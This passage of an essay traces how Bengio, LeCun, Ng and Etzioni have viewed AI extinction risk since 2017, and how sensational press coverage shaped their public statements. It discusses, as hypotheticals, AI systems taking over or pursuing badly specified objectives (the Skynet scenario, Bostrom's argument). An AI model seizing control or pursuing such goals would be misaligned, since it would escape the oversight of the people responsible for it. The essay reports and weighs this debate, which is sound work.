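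Years of silly headlines may have hardened Bengio's attitude without his noticing, but he suspected himself of a different bias. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that people suppress thoughts that threaten "who we think we are", which psychologists call motivated cognition, and that he had experienced his own research this way. A scientist who has spent decades building a technology has that reason to dismiss its dangers regardless of what newspapers print.

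Bad coverage didn't make Bengio return to his earlier view, either. He wrote his 2023 essay partly to correct the BBC, which had said in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said that, but he was still worried. By January 2026 he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" because of his research on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions about the world but have no goals of its own and take no actions. In Etzioni's terms, it would have intelligence without autonomy, but Bengio thinks engineers must deliberately separate the two, while most of the industry is working on agents.

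### LeCun, Ng and Etzioni since 2017

By 2017 LeCun thought Terminator pictures were becoming less common, but his opinion of the risk did not soften. In 2023 he called fears of extinction "preposterous". He said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that intelligence has nothing to do with wanting to take over. He argued that this desire belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are smart but lack it. His argument answers the Skynet scenario better than it answers Bostrom, who does not assume that an AI would want to dominate.

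In the same interview, LeCun also addressed badly specified goals. He wanted engineers to build in objectives, or "guardrails", that no output of the system could break, and he thought designing them would be somewhat like writing laws. He compared the work to the decades of engineering that made jet airliners safe. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died along the way. People could learn from those crashes because each killed a limited number, but the risk argument is about a failure that might leave nobody to learn from it.

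His deepest disagreement with Bengio is about the technology. In 2015 and 2016 LeCun, Ng and Bengio all said that programs could not learn well without labelled examples. Ng told Fortune that the existing methods for learning without them were "incredibly rudimentary". Language models have since solved much of this problem for text. They learn by predicting the next word, which requires no human labels because the text already contains the answer.

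LeCun had promoted this kind of learning for years, but he said in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he was surprised by how well it worked for text. He had been trying to do it with video, which is harder because a program can give a probability to every possible next word but not to every possible next frame. Bengio saw the success with language as a sign that human-level AI might be near, while LeCun sees the trouble with video as a sign that an essential idea is missing. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio called LeCun a friend and said they had debated many times. Their disagreement was about the technology, so better headlines probably wouldn't have brought them closer.

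In the 2026 conversation LeCun had "no question" that machines would one day match people in every domain, though he expected that "we will still be their boss". That May, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction talk "extremely destructive" because it depressed some teenagers. He also said that AI was "still not very good at reasoning", a claim already hard to reconcile with agents that could do a day's programming unaided. He no longer blamed picture editors, but told people to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. He had long complained about hype, and he now counted warnings of doom as part of it.

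Ng has been just as consistent. After leaving Baidu, he still thought that sentient AI might take hundreds of years, according to *AI Guru Andrew Ng on the Job Market of Tomorrow*. After ChatGPT appeared, he argued in an interview summarised by OODA Loop that warnings of extinction were overblown, and he became an outspoken critic of some attempts to regulate AI. In spring 2023 Bengio signed a letter asking for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, but Ng had not signed it by mid-April. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) suggested that he might be embarrassed about his old Mars comparison, though a simpler explanation for his not signing is that he still believed it.

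Etzioni's recent work fits his earlier priorities. In April 2024 he launched TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that fights political deepfakes, and in 2025 he co-founded Vercept, an AI start-up. Neither shows what he now thinks about extinction. His November 2016 reply to Dafoe and Russell in MIT Technology Review is more useful here. He wrote that a White House report had "allayed to some extent" his concern about how the media had misrepresented Bostrom, so he thought the problem was easing, as LeCun did. Yet eleven months later he opened his Stevens lecture by attacking the demon remark and the headlines again.

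### Where the coverage did matter

Researchers often responded to whichever claim the reporter raised. Knight asked Bengio about "unleashing the demon", and whether he had ever expected to have to explain that AI was not about to take over the world. Bengio could truthfully say that it wasn't about to without addressing what might happen later. A LessWrong reader wrote at the time that the interview thoroughly refuted the idea of *imminent* extinction but didn't address the rest, and he suspected that journalists had based their idea of the argument on a few brief celebrity remarks.

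Etzioni doesn't have the same excuse, because he chose the subjects of his own essays. Dafoe and Russell complained that he was "not even addressing" the reason *Superintelligence* had made such an impression. He knew the problem of harmful obedience well, having published on it in 1994. He was most likely writing for people who had read about demons and killer robots, and he wanted to correct what they believed. That was reasonable, but it left many of his readers thinking that an expert had refuted the whole case.

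The film images also made ridicule easy. Ng could get a laugh from "evil killer robots" that he could not have got from "wrongly specified objectives". Bengio later wrote that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction was incompatible with being open-minded, and he made the same criticism of people who were certain of doom.

It is harder to show that the coverage kept people quiet. Researchers who expressed concern risked appearing next to a picture of the Terminator, as Russell knew. But LeCun and Etzioni both signed the 2015 open letter, so that risk did not deter them from making a mild public statement. None of the researchers discussed here has said that he accepted the risk argument in 2015 and hid his view because of the headlines. The clearest case of someone holding back involves an employer. Courthouse News reported that Hinton retired from Google so that he could speak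 more freely, and he would have had that reason even if the press had covered AI risk carefully.

Etzioni's 2016 survey of AAAI Fellows was anonymous, so their doubts about timing were probably not a pose for reporters. But it covered only timing, so we don't know how many of them were privately more worried about the danger than they sounded.
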